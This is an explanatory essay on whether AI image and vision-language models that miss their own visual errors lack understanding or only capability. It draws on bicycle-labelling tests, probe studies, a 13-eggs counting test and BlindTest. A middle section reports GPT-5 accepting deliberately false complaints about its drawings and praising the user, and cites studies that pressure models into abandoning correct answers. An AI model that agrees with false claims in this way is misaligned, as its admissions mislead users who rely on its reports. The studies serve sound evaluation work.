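# When AI models miss their own visual errors: lack of understanding or a limit of current capabilities?

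## The dispute and the systems it concerns

AI systems that draw pictures, or answer questions about them, often produce something plausible but wrong and show no sign of noticing. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), so even a rare error occurs often. Some writers take these unnoticed errors as evidence that the systems understand nothing of what they draw or describe. Others attribute the errors to limits in perception, attention or checking, which they expect better systems to overcome.

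The dispute concerns errors like one from April 2026, when ChatGPT's new image model drew a bicycle. The drawing looked convincing enough at first glance, but the model had labelled the large gear on the back wheel "rear brake". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”* (2026), concluded that the system "doesn't actually understand how the various parts function". Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* criticizes similar labels on a drawing of a possum.

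The argument behind such verdicts runs as follows:

1. The error is plain to anyone who understands the subject.
2. The model had the means to see the error.
3. The model did not notice it.
4. So the model does not understand the subject.

Marcus argues directly for the opening premise, saying that racers, mechanics and designers would see the faults at once, even if the average person could not draw the more elaborate tandem he later requested. The claim that the model had the means to see the error usually goes unstated, but it is important because a model cannot overlook an error that never reached it. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that anyone who understands a subject and can see a mistake in it will notice the mistake.

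The most similar formal argument concerns text. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin by explaining why exams work for people. An interpretation of a concept, such as the haiku, is a function that marks every relevant string as valid (1) or invalid (0), and c is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand haikus in only a few ways, so examiners can find a small set of questions, a "keystone", such that any human interpretation that agrees with c on the keystone agrees with c everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it agrees with c on the keystone but departs from c elsewhere. Passing the exam then doesn't show that the model understands the concept, because it can misunderstand in ways that people don't.

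Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts and then to use them. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. In classifying examples, about 27% of answers were wrong, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind those of late 2026.

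Mancoridis and colleagues open with an example that fits poorly with the argument from unnoticed errors. GPT-4o explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, writes lines that break it, and then, when asked, recognises that the lines do not rhyme, so it was able to detect the error. Mancoridis and colleagues treat the incoherence itself as the sign of missing understanding, because no human would combine those three answers. One could equally say that the model has the relevant ability and failed to apply it while writing. Choosing between such readings for pictures requires knowing what input the systems receive and when.

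### How a model reads a picture

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a typical design. An image encoder turns small patches of the picture into lists of numbers, called vectors. A small network, the merger, compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into a single token, the unit in which language models handle text. A language model then processes the picture tokens and the words of the question together. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), describing the previous generation of the same family, explains that the picture vectors are placed in the language model's context like the vectors for any other token.

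The language part writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, it assigns a weight to every part of its input so far, both picture and words, and draws on each part according to that weight. This is called attention. The language part never goes back to the pixels, so if the encoder or the merger blurs a thin label line, the line is lost unless the system has a tool for cropping the picture and encoding it again. To limit this loss, Qwen3-VL feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language part. Even a detail that is preserved can have little effect on the answer because the model gives it low weight.

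Many current models write a reasoning trace, a text in which they work towards an answer before giving it. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* covers both ordinary versions and "thinking" ones, which write long traces. The makers train the thinking versions first on examples of long step-by-step reasoning, then on the outputs of stronger models, then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. A model can check the picture again while writing a trace. But the trace also becomes part of the model's input, so an early misdescription of the picture can influence everything the model writes afterwards.

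### How a model makes a picture

Most image generators, models that produce a picture from a text request, work by diffusion. During training, a network learns to remove random noise from pictures. In use, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the text request, until a picture is left. No step in this process takes the finished picture as input. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* that a generator that produces a picture in one go cannot detect or fix the picture's flaws.

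A unified model learns both to interpret and to generate images. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) groups these models by how closely they integrate the two tasks. Some convert images into tokens and predict them one at a time, like words. Text and images then form a single sequence, according to the survey *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (2025). Others use one network for both text and images but generate the images by diffusion. In the least integrated models, a vision-language model passes a summary of the request to a separate diffusion model.

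BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance, is one of the models that run diffusion inside the shared network. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes its two encoders, one for interpreting pictures and one for making them, and its two sets of internal parameters, which share attention at every layer. Text that follows a picture can attend to the finished, clean version but not to the noisy stages before it. The paper notes that the makers of two commercial systems, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, have not disclosed their techniques. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) gives a hint in a sample picture of a whiteboard that reads "tokens -> [transformer] -> [diffusion] -> pixels". It also states that earlier pictures stay in the chat context, where the model can build on them.

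A model that both recognises and generates images can be much better at the first task than the second. *GIR-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 300 animals, plants and places. BAGEL recognised 94% of them in photographs. When asked to draw them from indirect descriptions, it scored 0.295 on a measure of similarity to real photographs, barely above the 0.288 of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which only generates images. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 reached 0.689, so the gap is not fixed. *UniCorn* (2026) likewise reports that unified models can accurately criticise the errors in an image and still fail to generate the same scene correctly.

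Language models can also draw by writing code, for instance in SVG, a text format that lists shapes and their coordinates. A separate program renders the code, and the model sees the picture only if a person or tool sends it back. Even without the picture, the code may mean something to the model. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite an internal feature for eyes that responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley and to the lines of SVG that draw an eye.

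Whether a system receives its own picture therefore depends as much on what its builders have put around the model as on the model itself. *T-GUI* (Lyu, Wong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a request for a cup behind a woman. A system may reason at length about the request before drawing, but that reasoning happens before there is a picture to inspect. It may draw several versions and choose the best, but this helps only if one of them is right, and in the paper's example every version puts the cup in front. Or it may inspect the picture, write an instruction for correcting it, and edit it. BAGEL does not run this last loop by itself, so Fan and colleagues had to write an external controller that returns each picture to the model as a new turn. Checking a picture partway through drawing takes more work still. In *UniRect-CoT* (2026), the system must estimate the clean picture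 from the noisy intermediate state before the model's interpreting side can inspect it.

ChatGPT Images 2.0, the model that drew the bicycle, may or may not have checked its output. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) lists the ability to "double-check its output" among the model's features. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes an instant mode and a thinking mode, which adds reasoning and tools to the drawing process. It also describes a separate monitor that examines every finished picture for breaches of content policy, a check that would not catch a mislabeled gear. Marcus does not say which mode drew the bicycle, so even in this example it remains open whether the model had the means to see the error.

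### Looking inside with probes

When a model gives a wrong answer about a picture, it may have lacked the needed information or had it and failed to use it. Researchers try to tell these cases apart with linear probes, which are simple classifiers (or, for quantities, simple regressions) trained on a model's internal numbers to test whether those numbers contain a given piece of information. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) applied this method to charts, training probes at every layer of the image encoder and the language part to predict the coordinates of data points. It used 1,200 images for training and tested the probes on 400 others with positions absent from the training images. If the coordinates can't be read in the encoder, perception failed. If they can be read there and the answer is still wrong, the fault lies later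 in the model.

*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) reports a stark example of the second pattern. In its task, a model must judge which numbered dot a line segment points to. Probes on the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-32B recovered the line's angle to within about 2.2 degrees on average, and to within 2.4 degrees after the merger, where the language part takes over. A readout from the encoder missed the right dot by 0.71 dots, while the model's own answers missed by 4.22 dots on one question and 5.60 on another. The probes came from only 68 images, but it is hard to attribute a six- to eightfold difference in error to the small sample.

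Colour gives a similar result. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), some models shown a picture of, say, a blue banana answer "yellow". Probes could read "blue" from the internal numbers about equally well whether the model answered correctly or not. For counting, the evidence is more mixed. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines cases where a model gave the familiar number instead of the true one, using small neural networks as probes, which can pick up more than linear ones. The true count was strongly readable partway through processing in 49.8% of these cases for a 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. In the remaining cases, about half for the smaller model and over a third for the larger, perception may have been at fault.

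A successful probe shows that information is available in a model, but not that the model uses it. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a stricter test, under which an internal state represents something only if it also helps cause the model's behaviour. Researchers check this by changing the state and observing the output. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) warns that error-detecting probes trained on the image encoder probably pick up how crowded a scene is, since models make more mistakes on crowded scenes. Fan and colleagues found that a probe on BAGEL could tell the model's correct drawings from its faulty ones with a score of 0.80 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They conclude that the model "already knows" whether its image is correct, but the probe may similarly be responding partly to how hard the request was.

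### Three senses of understanding

The conclusion of the argument is also less definite than it looks, because "understanding" has at least three meanings in this debate.

- Reliable use across situations. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls this functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks.
- An internal model of how things work. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes two AI researchers who tie understanding to such models: Yann LeCun, who sees them as what animals may have and current machines lack, and Andrew Ng, who thinks language models have them to some extent.
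- Conscious grasp, the experience of something making sense. *Six misconceptions about large language models* denies this to language models while granting that they have rich internal representations.

The bicycle complaint is about how parts function, so it belongs to the first two senses. A mislabelled gear is weak evidence about consciousness either way, and people who consciously understand bicycles also mislabel things.

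Beckmann and Queloz divide the middle sense further, into having concepts, tracking facts, and grasping the principles that connect those facts. A model could have an adequate concept of a brake and know that bicycles have two, yet lack the principle that a brake must press on something that turns with the wheel. They also argue that shallow statistical shortcuts and more principled mechanisms coexist in the same model. If so, one bad drawing shows only which kind of mechanism produced it, and many drawings would be needed to show that the model lacks the more principled kind.

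### Four explanations and what they predict

There are four competing explanations for why a model misses its own visual errors. The no-understanding explanation is that the model has no grasp of what the picture shows. The poor-perception explanation is that the necessary visual detail is lost or distorted as the model takes in the picture. The unused-ability explanation is that the model could detect the error but does not use that ability unless prompted. The no-view explanation is that the part of the system that could judge the picture never receives it. This last explanation can apply only to pictures the system made itself, because a model that answers a question about an uploaded photograph has received the photograph.

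| Explanation | Asked to look again | The error is someone else's | Internals probed | A newer model is tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No understanding | Still misses it, or objects at random | Misses it just as often | No usable trace of what is wrong | Familiar cases improve, unfamiliar ones still fail |
| Poor perception | Misses it unless the picture is larger or clearer | Misses it just as often | Detail already missing or garbled in the image encoder | Improves with a better encoder or higher resolution |
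| Unused ability | Finds it | Finds it more often, if judging others' work prompts a check | Detail present, but the answer ignores it | Improves with training to check, even with the same encoder |
| No view | Finds it once the picture comes back as input | Finds it, because the picture arrives as input | No trace of the finished picture until it comes back | Improves when the system returns pictures to the model |

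Asking a model to look again is a weak test if the question gives the answer away. In an exchange in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), ChatGPT agrees that a coffee cup it drew with holes through its walls would leak, offers a corrected version, and draws much the same cup. Such agreement does not count as finding the error. Progress between models is also ambiguous evidence, because all four explanations allow for it. OpenAI says that Images 2.5, the September 2026 successor to the model behind the bicycle, is more accurate when pictures include real-world information. A new model's performance on an object it is unlikely to have seen in training is more informative, which is why Marcus moved from an ordinary bicycle to a tandem with luggage.

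More than one explanation can also apply to the same system. A system may not receive its own drawing, and its encoder might lose the label lines even if it did. Different errors by the same model can also have different causes. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) found that some wrong answers from four vision-language models arose before the model had recognised the object in the picture, and others arose afterwards. The table helps show which explanation each result favours in the cases that follow, though most cases provide information for only one or two of its columns.

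## Mislabelled drawings of bicycles and animals

Marcus has set bicycle problems for image generators since 2022. His reasoning began with the clearest hint of trouble he had seen by then, a generated picture from the graphic designer Irina Blok of a coffee cup that could not have held its coffee. But in *Form, function, and the giant gulf between drawing a picture and understanding* (2022), he decided that pictures like this make poor evidence, because nobody can say what an impossible object ought to look like, and a person given the same request might draw the same thing.

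After a conversation with the philosopher David Chalmers, Marcus turned to requests that have a right answer and identify parts by their function. One was "Sketch a bicycle and label the parts that roll on the ground." Another asked for a sketch of a person with the parts that hold things coloured purple. A system could learn how bicycles look from millions of pictures without learning what any part is for. These requests should expose that gap, because the system has to work out which part performs the function and then locate that part in the picture.

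The image generators of 2022 did badly. When asked to make the parts for holding purple, Stable Diffusion managed one marginal success in nine further tries. It also struggled with "a white bicycle with green wheels", which names the part instead of describing its function. Marcus counted this as another failure, but it weakens his other results. If a generator can't reliably colour a part that the request names, its failure to colour a part described by function is weak evidence that it has no grasp of function.

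Marcus later made the complaint more general, using a Midjourney picture of an old man with a unicorn. The horn passes through the man's head without injuring him, and one hand has six fingers. Marcus argued that current systems achieve local coherence, between neighbouring words or pixels, without a global comprehension of the world. On this view, they break their data into tiny pieces and reassemble them, with no fact-checker to assess the result. But a system might lack a checker and still contain the knowledge that a checker would need.

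The bicycle drawing of April 2026 fits the local-coherence claim well. Besides the rear gear labelled "rear brake", Marcus found what seemed to be the actual rear brake labelled "seat stay" (a tube of the frame) and a "spoke" label pointing at blank space. He explains that the system put the "rear brake" label at the centre of the back wheel, where many modern bicycles have a disc brake, but the bicycle in the drawing had an older type of brake. The label's position would be normal on some bicycles but is wrong on this one.

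The spoke label points at nothing. A misconception about spokes wouldn't explain that, so it looks like a slip in placing the line. The tandem Marcus requested next is better evidence for him, because the bicycle itself is drawn wrong as well as mislabelled. The rear derailleur, which moves the chain between gears, sits inside the back wheel. The rear handlebar is shaped like a saddle, and the "rear brake" label points to part of the luggage rack.

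### Davis's repeated trials

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who often writes with Marcus, reran a fixed list of 17 requests as the systems changed. The list includes Marcus's function requests and others for animals and objects with unusual parts. Davis gives ChatGPT three chances at each request and describes what is wrong after each incorrect picture. His log of the November 2024 round, *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, and his July 2025 report under the same title give the requests and corrections in full. The table shows about half of the items.

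| Request | November 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit with four ears | Wrong three times | Right first time |
| Violin with strings but no bridge | Wrong three times, with nearly identical pictures | Right first time |
| Ladder with a part you stand on labelled | Wrong three times | Right first time |
| Bicycle with the parts that roll on the ground labelled | Wrong three times | Right first time |
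| White bicycle with green wheels | Wrong three times | Right first time |
| Airplane with eagle's wings | Wrong three times | Wrong three times (ordinary wings as well as eagle's) |
| White bike with the parts you push with your feet orange | Wrong three times | Second pedal still missing at the third try |
| White bicycle with no wheels | Wrong three times | Chain still wrong at the third try |
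| Coffee cup with many holes | Wrong throughout | Wrong throughout |

The failure counts for November differ slightly. Soon after that round, Marcus and Davis reported 13 failures out of 17. Davis gave 11 in his July report, but his item-by-item notes mark five requests as met, which leaves 12 failures. Some pictures were borderline. The gold airplane with purple wings, for example, passes only if the stabilizers at the back count as wings. In July 2025 ChatGPT failed four of the 17, plus a new request for a bicycle with both pedals visible. Between the two rounds, OpenAI had replaced DALL-E 3, ChatGPT's previous image generator, with image generation by GPT-4o itself.

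The kind of failure also changed. By July 2025 ChatGPT could label the parts that roll and the part you stand on. Even in the orange-pedal item, Davis objected to a missing pedal and an odd handlebar, not to the choice of parts. Marcus had devised these requests to test knowledge of function, but they mostly no longer produced errors about function. The remaining bicycle faults concerned how parts fit together. One was a chain that did not form a loop, and Davis remarked that the AI apparently "has no idea that a bicycle chain is cyclic". In the new item, the first picture showed a bicycle that Davis judged impossible to pedal, and a later attempt was again missing a pedal.

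Marcus could reply that understanding a bicycle includes knowing how its parts work together, and that naming the wheels was always the easy part of the test. That is fair, but it implies that understanding is a matter of degree and that models already had some in 2025. The no-understanding explanation, as its proponents usually state it, doesn't allow for partial understanding.

### The coffee cup with holes

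The most revealing item on Davis's list is the coffee cup, because there ChatGPT discussed the fault at length. In July 2025 the exchange went as follows:

1. Davis asked for a coffee cup with many holes and received a picture of one.
2. He objected that this was not physically possible, since the coffee would stream out, and asked for another try.
3. He told ChatGPT that the new picture was still physically impossible.
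4. ChatGPT replied in words. It agreed, explained that a cup with open holes through its walls would leak, and offered a double-walled version with decorative holes outside and a solid liner inside.
5. Davis accepted the offer. The next picture showed no visible liner, and the cup would still have leaked.

The opening request has the weakness Marcus identified in 2022, because a cup full of holes is a strange thing to want and a surreal picture is a reasonable response. Davis noted after the November round that an empty cup would have avoided all the problems. But the standard was clear from the second step on, when he asked for a cup that could exist.

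The part of the system that writes text proposed a good remedy, a liner, which Davis had never mentioned. Working out that an inner wall would hold the coffee while leaving the holes visible is reasoning about function, which Marcus's tests were meant to detect. The part that draws did not carry out the remedy. Either the liner was lost from the instruction before it reached that part, or the instruction arrived intact and that part could not depart from its usual picture of a cup with holes. We can't tell which from the exchange.

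The admission also doesn't show whether the model looked at its own picture. A language model that had never received the picture could have written much the same reply from the conversation alone, because the request mentioned holes and Davis had said that coffee would stream out of them.

In the November 2024 round, ChatGPT's text described the request, not the resulting image. It presented a rabbit "now with four long ears" when the rabbit had two. It twice described violin strings as lying flat against the body, as they would without a bridge, but the picture still showed the bridge. Marcus and Davis said that the text correctly reflected the prompt but the image generator could not turn it into a correct picture. This favours the no-view explanation for the DALL-E 3 period, or at least shows that any view the model had of the picture did not influence what it wrote. The July 2025 cup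 is harder to explain that way, because OpenAI said that earlier pictures stay in the context of a chat with GPT-4o.

### Recognition or agreement

A simple control would be to tell the model that a correct picture is wrong. This would show whether an admission like the one about the cup involves recognising the fault. If the model defends the correct picture, its admissions in other cases are evidence that it recognises faults, but if it apologises just as readily, they are not.

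Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, ran this control informally. In August 2025 he asked GPT-5 to draw a possum with five body parts labelled. According to Mind Matters' *What Kind of a “PhD-level Expert” Is ChatGPT 5.0?* (2025), four of the labels were wrong, with the nose label pointing to a leg and the tail label to a foot. He then tried to repeat the test but mistyped "possum" as "posse", and GPT-5 drew a group of cowboys. The head and foot labels were acceptable, but the ear and shoulder labels pointed to hats, and a label reading "FAND" pointed to a knee.

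In Mind Matters' *GPT 5.0 Doesn't Understand But Is Eager to Please*, Smith reports that he deliberately made five false complaints about a picture's labels and GPT-5 accepted all of them. When he asked why the foot label was pointing at a shoulder, GPT-5 praised his good eye and offered to fix it. It also agreed that the head label was pointing at a hand, and it accepted a complaint about a hand label that was no longer in the picture. It had one partial success. When Smith asked what a "fand" was, it worked out that the word should be "hand", which requires only spelling, but it did not mention the knee.

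Judging by this exchange, GPT-5's admissions of errors in its own drawings were no evidence that it recognised them. But this was one conversation with one model, and each time GPT-5 agreed, its answer became part of the input for the next reply, which may have made it more likely to agree again.

Several studies have run the control on pictures supplied by the researchers, but none appears to have run it systematically on a chat model's own drawings. *Benchmarking Gaslighting Negation Attacks Against Reasoning Models* (2025) sets out the basic design: the model answers a question about a picture correctly, the researchers tell it that it is wrong, and they count how often it changes its answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for five more recent models, tested on clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs of people.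 It includes only the questions that a model had answered correctly without pressure.

Davis's exchange most resembles the condition in which the model has already answered and the user then simply asserts a wrong answer. Grok-4.2-Reasoning adopted the wrong answer 31% of the time, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview 40%, Mistral-Small-4 58%, Claude-Sonnet-4.6 60% and GPT-5.4-Mini 68%. If a model accepted every true complaint and 68% of false ones, "you're right" would be only about one and a half times as likely after a true complaint as after a false one. At 31%, it would be about three times as likely, so the admission would be some evidence that the model recognised its error, though less than the confident wording suggests.

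Islam and colleagues took the mathematical questions on which models had given in to a user's wrong claim and gave each model back its own earlier reasoning. The models returned to the right answer in 79.2% of cases. This points to the unused-ability explanation, since the models could evidently read the figures but let the user's claim override the reading. However, *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025) found that models give in more often about pictures than about equivalent text, and more often still as the picture's resolution falls. Weak perception therefore probably contributes too, with models deferring to the user more when they have less visual information. Neither result necessarily applies to the coffee cup, where the model was judging its own work and may not have inspected it at all.

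### Where the labels go

Smith concluded from the possum and the posse that language models do not know what words mean or how they relate to the real world. The linguist Mark Liberman repeated the test on Language Log with a cat and a human hand, and again got good pictures with absurd labels. When a reader asked how a psychology undergraduate would do, Liberman predicted a very bad drawing with correct labels, the opposite of what GPT-5 produced.

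Two details from the same discussion count against Smith's reading. Liberman had expected GPT-5 to do as badly or worse at labelling a picture it had not made. He tried one uploaded picture and GPT-5 "did OK", although a commenter pointed out that the hand label was still on an empty spot. If GPT-5 had no idea what "hand" or "ear" referred to, changing the picture should not have helped. Another commenter noticed that the words around the possum were in roughly sensible places, but the connecting lines led to the wrong spots. All the lines seemed to run at multiples of 45 degrees. A generator that draws label lines in only a few standard directions will often miss the ear, even if the rest of the system knows what an ear is.

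One uploaded picture is very little evidence, and nobody has confirmed the 45-degree pattern on a larger set. Still, Smith's account predicts errors of meaning, such as calling a tail a nose. A misplaced line looks like the same error to a reader, because it makes a correct label point to the wrong part. A test could separate the two by asking the model to list the coordinates of each part in its finished drawing and having ordinary software draw the lines.

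### Thirteen eggs

In November 2026, a counting test spread through Chinese social media. A user had repeatedly asked Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, to draw 13 eggs, and each time it admitted its mistake but failed to correct it. In *生成13个鸡蛋难倒一众AI？* (2026), a journalist at Upstream News (上游新闻) tried to reproduce the failure. Asked for 13 eggs, Doubao drew 12 in neat rows. Asked for 14, it wrote that it would add one egg to the previous version, and drew 13. Tencent's Yuanbao and Alibaba's Qwen also made errors.

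In its answer to the second request, Doubao seems to have carried out the addition correctly, since 12 eggs plus one is 13. Its mistake was to treat the previous picture as containing the 13 eggs the journalist had requested, when it contained 12. This could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect from a system that relies on the request as its record of what it drew.

Chinese experts mostly rejected the idea that the failure to draw 13 eggs showed a lack of intelligence. In *AI集体翻车！“13个鸡蛋”为啥就那么难画？* (科技日报 [Science and Technology Daily], 2026), Li Bohan of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics explains that diffusion models have no built-in counter. They refine the whole picture out of noise instead of adding eggs one by one and stopping at 13. He regards understanding "13" and drawing 13 things as entirely different matters. Training pictures make the task harder because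 egg boxes usually hold 12, 16 or 30. In a China National Radio report, *“AI画不对13个鸡蛋”冲上热搜 大模型还需要补哪些短板* (李, 2026), Wang Jinqiao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences adds that 13 is prime, so 13 eggs can't form the tidy rectangle that the models tend to draw.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, tested how number words affect the pictures made by five open image generators. They generated pairs of pictures from the same starting noise and changed only the number in the prompt, so any difference between the two pictures came from the number. For requests between two and eight, the larger number produced more objects in 80 to 99% of the pairs whose counts differed. For requests between 12 and 25, the figure was 57% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which is hard to distinguish from chance, and 73% and 78% for two newer models, FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image. The newer models'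 results are about as good as those of a simulated estimator whose guesses are typically off by a third or so.

The phrase "keeps no count" is accurate about exact numbers but too strong to describe every generator. When asked for 12 to 30 objects, the best of the five drew the exact number in only 21% of pictures, but it drew more objects as the requested number rose, at least up to 25. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Yue and Vance found that the requested number reaches the part that draws and affects the first steps, but doesn't push the count in a consistent direction. The model could often draw the right number once something else had decided where the objects would go. When Yue and Vance started it from a noisy grid containing the right number of objects, people counted that number in 59% of the finished pictures, against 4% when the model had only the words.

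A second reason for failure would apply even to a generator that started with the right number. Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, model a picture as having M places where an object can appear as a separate thing. If a generator puts n objects into these places independently and at random, the chance that no two land in the same place is

(1 − 1/M)(1 − 2/M) … (1 − (n − 1)/M).

For 13 eggs and 100 places this comes to about 44%. In the other cases at least two eggs merge and the picture shows too few. Real generators do not scatter objects independently, and the model doesn't account for pictures with too many eggs or a preference for boxes of 12. It does predict that regular layouts help, and in NumBench grids did better than the other guided layouts. Science and Technology Daily similarly advises asking for 13 eggs in rows of five, four and four.

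The eggs mainly test drawing, though, and a system can draw badly and still notice its mistakes. To notice a wrong number of eggs, it would have to count them in the finished picture, and vision-language models are unreliable at counting too. Upstream News cites an experiment in which an open Qwen model counted correctly in only 10.0% of pictures containing between 10 and 20 objects. Its accuracy was 50.4% when lines divided each picture into four regions. Doubao might therefore still have reported 13 eggs if it had inspected its picture of 12. Li Bohan recommends adding separate detection software to count the objects and trigger a correction, which is one of several ways to have a generator's drafts inspected.

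### What hand-picked examples can establish

Critics of these tests often say the examples are cherry-picked. The April 2026 bicycle was selected, but by someone who apparently believed it met Marcus's challenge and sent it to him. Marcus then found the errors. Smith says he gave GPT-5 three prompts and reported all three results. That avoids selective reporting, but the prompts themselves were still selected. Smith chose them after years of testing language models and was "not at all surprised" that they caused trouble.

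Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) wrote 14 prompts aimed at suspected weaknesses of DALL-E 2 and published all ten pictures for each in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*. For five prompts, at least one picture was fully right, but no prompt had ten right pictures. The success rate is therefore 5 in 14 if the system has to succeed only once per prompt, and zero if it has to succeed every time. They point out that one success is enough for an artist choosing among drafts, while a safety-critical application needs the system to succeed every time.

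Single attempts are especially misleading when a model succeeds only some of the time. Wang Jinqiao puts the usual first-try accuracy for more than ten similar objects at 30 to 50%. At 40%, a model fails all three of a user's attempts about one time in five, so three failures tell the user little. Science and Technology Daily reports that one user tried nine models and four drew 13 eggs at the first attempt. At that rate, nine equally good models would produce about four successes by chance, so the result is no reason to rank the four above the other five.

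A single picture can refute a universal claim. The possum picture shows that GPT-5 did not always behave like the "PhD-level expert" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described. Smith and Marcus want to infer from a few failures that an ability is absent, which requires the failures to persist across attempts, wordings and new versions. Davis's list is the best evidence on whether they do, and most of the failures on it did not persist. Marcus and Davis themselves warned that it is dangerous to describe an AI system's errors in terms that suit human errors, and doubly so from a small number of examples.

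Larger tests support Marcus better than his own examples do, at least on local coherence. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) lists typical faults in generated scientific diagrams, including garbled labels, invented components and arrows that show activation instead of inhibition. *SciDiagBench* (2026), which scores many types of diagram, found a recurring gap between how well diagrams are organised and how accurate they are. Planning the content before drawing did not always help. PaperBanana, a system that does this, scored lower for accurate content than plain generation in two categories.

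For counting, the results depend heavily on the measure and the date of the test. NumBench tested nine systems and found all of them weak above 50 objects, but its OpenAI pictures came from DALL-E 3 in early 2025. It also scores pictures by percentage error, a kind of measure that Yue and Vance criticise. They calculate that, for requests from 12 to 30 objects, a model that always drew 16 would be off by only 27% on average, and would score better than a model whose counts rose with the number requested but matched it only loosely.

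Published tests have not kept up with the newest image generators. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November 2026, and its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) stresses speed, animation and more precise editing. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Davis's list on it, or a set of its labelled bicycle drawings large enough to give an error rate. The most recent evidence on everyday requests is the egg test, which several widely used systems still failed in late November 2026, while others passed.

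## Overlapping circles and animals with an extra leg

In *AMVICC*, Basappa, Goel and colleagues (2026) gave matching tasks to 11 vision-language models and three image generators, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Counting was among the weakest of nine categories for both groups. Reading errors are easier to interpret than drawing errors because the no-view explanation does not apply. Researchers can also control the picture exactly, so they can move two circles slightly apart or add one leg to a dog and see how the answer changes.

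### An eye test for models

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced BlindTest, a set of seven tasks inspired by an optometrist's eye test. The pictures contain little more than lines, circles, squares and letters, so general knowledge doesn't help much. The researchers tested four leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

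| Task | Average of the four models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often two lines cross | 56.84% | 33.33% |
| Say whether two circles overlap or touch | 86.70% | 50% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 79.36% | 5.77% |
| Count overlapping circles | 39.44% | 20% |
| Count overlapping pentagons (same task, other shape) | 30.99% | 20% |
| Count nested squares | 74.99% | 25% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 47.35% | 4.55% |
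| Count the single-coloured paths between two stations | 48.90% | 33.33% |

The four models averaged 58.07% overall, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 77.84%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expected people to get everything right. All four models are now long out of date, as is Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 72.75% in the paper's March 2025 revision. These scores don't measure what the models of December 2026 can do, but the pattern of errors still helps in choosing between explanations.

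Much of the pattern looks like poor visual perception. GPT-4o judged 96% of the pictures correctly when two circles were half a diameter apart, 67% at a quarter of a diameter, and only 18% at a twentieth, where it usually mistook the narrow gap for an overlap. A model that did not understand "overlapping" would not improve so steadily as the gap widened. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to make the opposite error, missing about a third of the slightest overlaps. In the letter task, every model could read the whole word, but wrong answers tended to be letters next to the circled one.

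The researchers then spread the overlapping circles out until they no longer touched. Claude 3 Sonnet's score rose from 30% to 96% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 66% to 100%. On this task, only the two Claude models reached the near-perfect performance that the paper's summary describes at wide spacing. GPT-4o still scored 66% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51%.

All four models scored between 83% and 100% when counting five circles arranged like the Olympic rings. With a sixth circle, GPT-4o fell to 38%, Claude 3 Sonnet to 26%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 70% and Gemini to zero. When Gemini miscounted a picture with more than five circles, it answered "5" in 99.74% of cases. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored much lower on five pentagons in a similar arrangement. The high scores on five circles are therefore probably due more to familiarity with the Olympic logo than to counting, and Rahmanzadehgervi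 and colleagues interpret them the same way.

Longer reasoning did not help. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Thinking averaged 71.59%, about the same as the ordinary version. When shown eight circles, it wrote in its reasoning trace that it could see seven, then that it would count again to be sure, and then that there were seven. Nothing in the trace suggests that it looked at the picture again for the second count.

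### What the image encoder had kept

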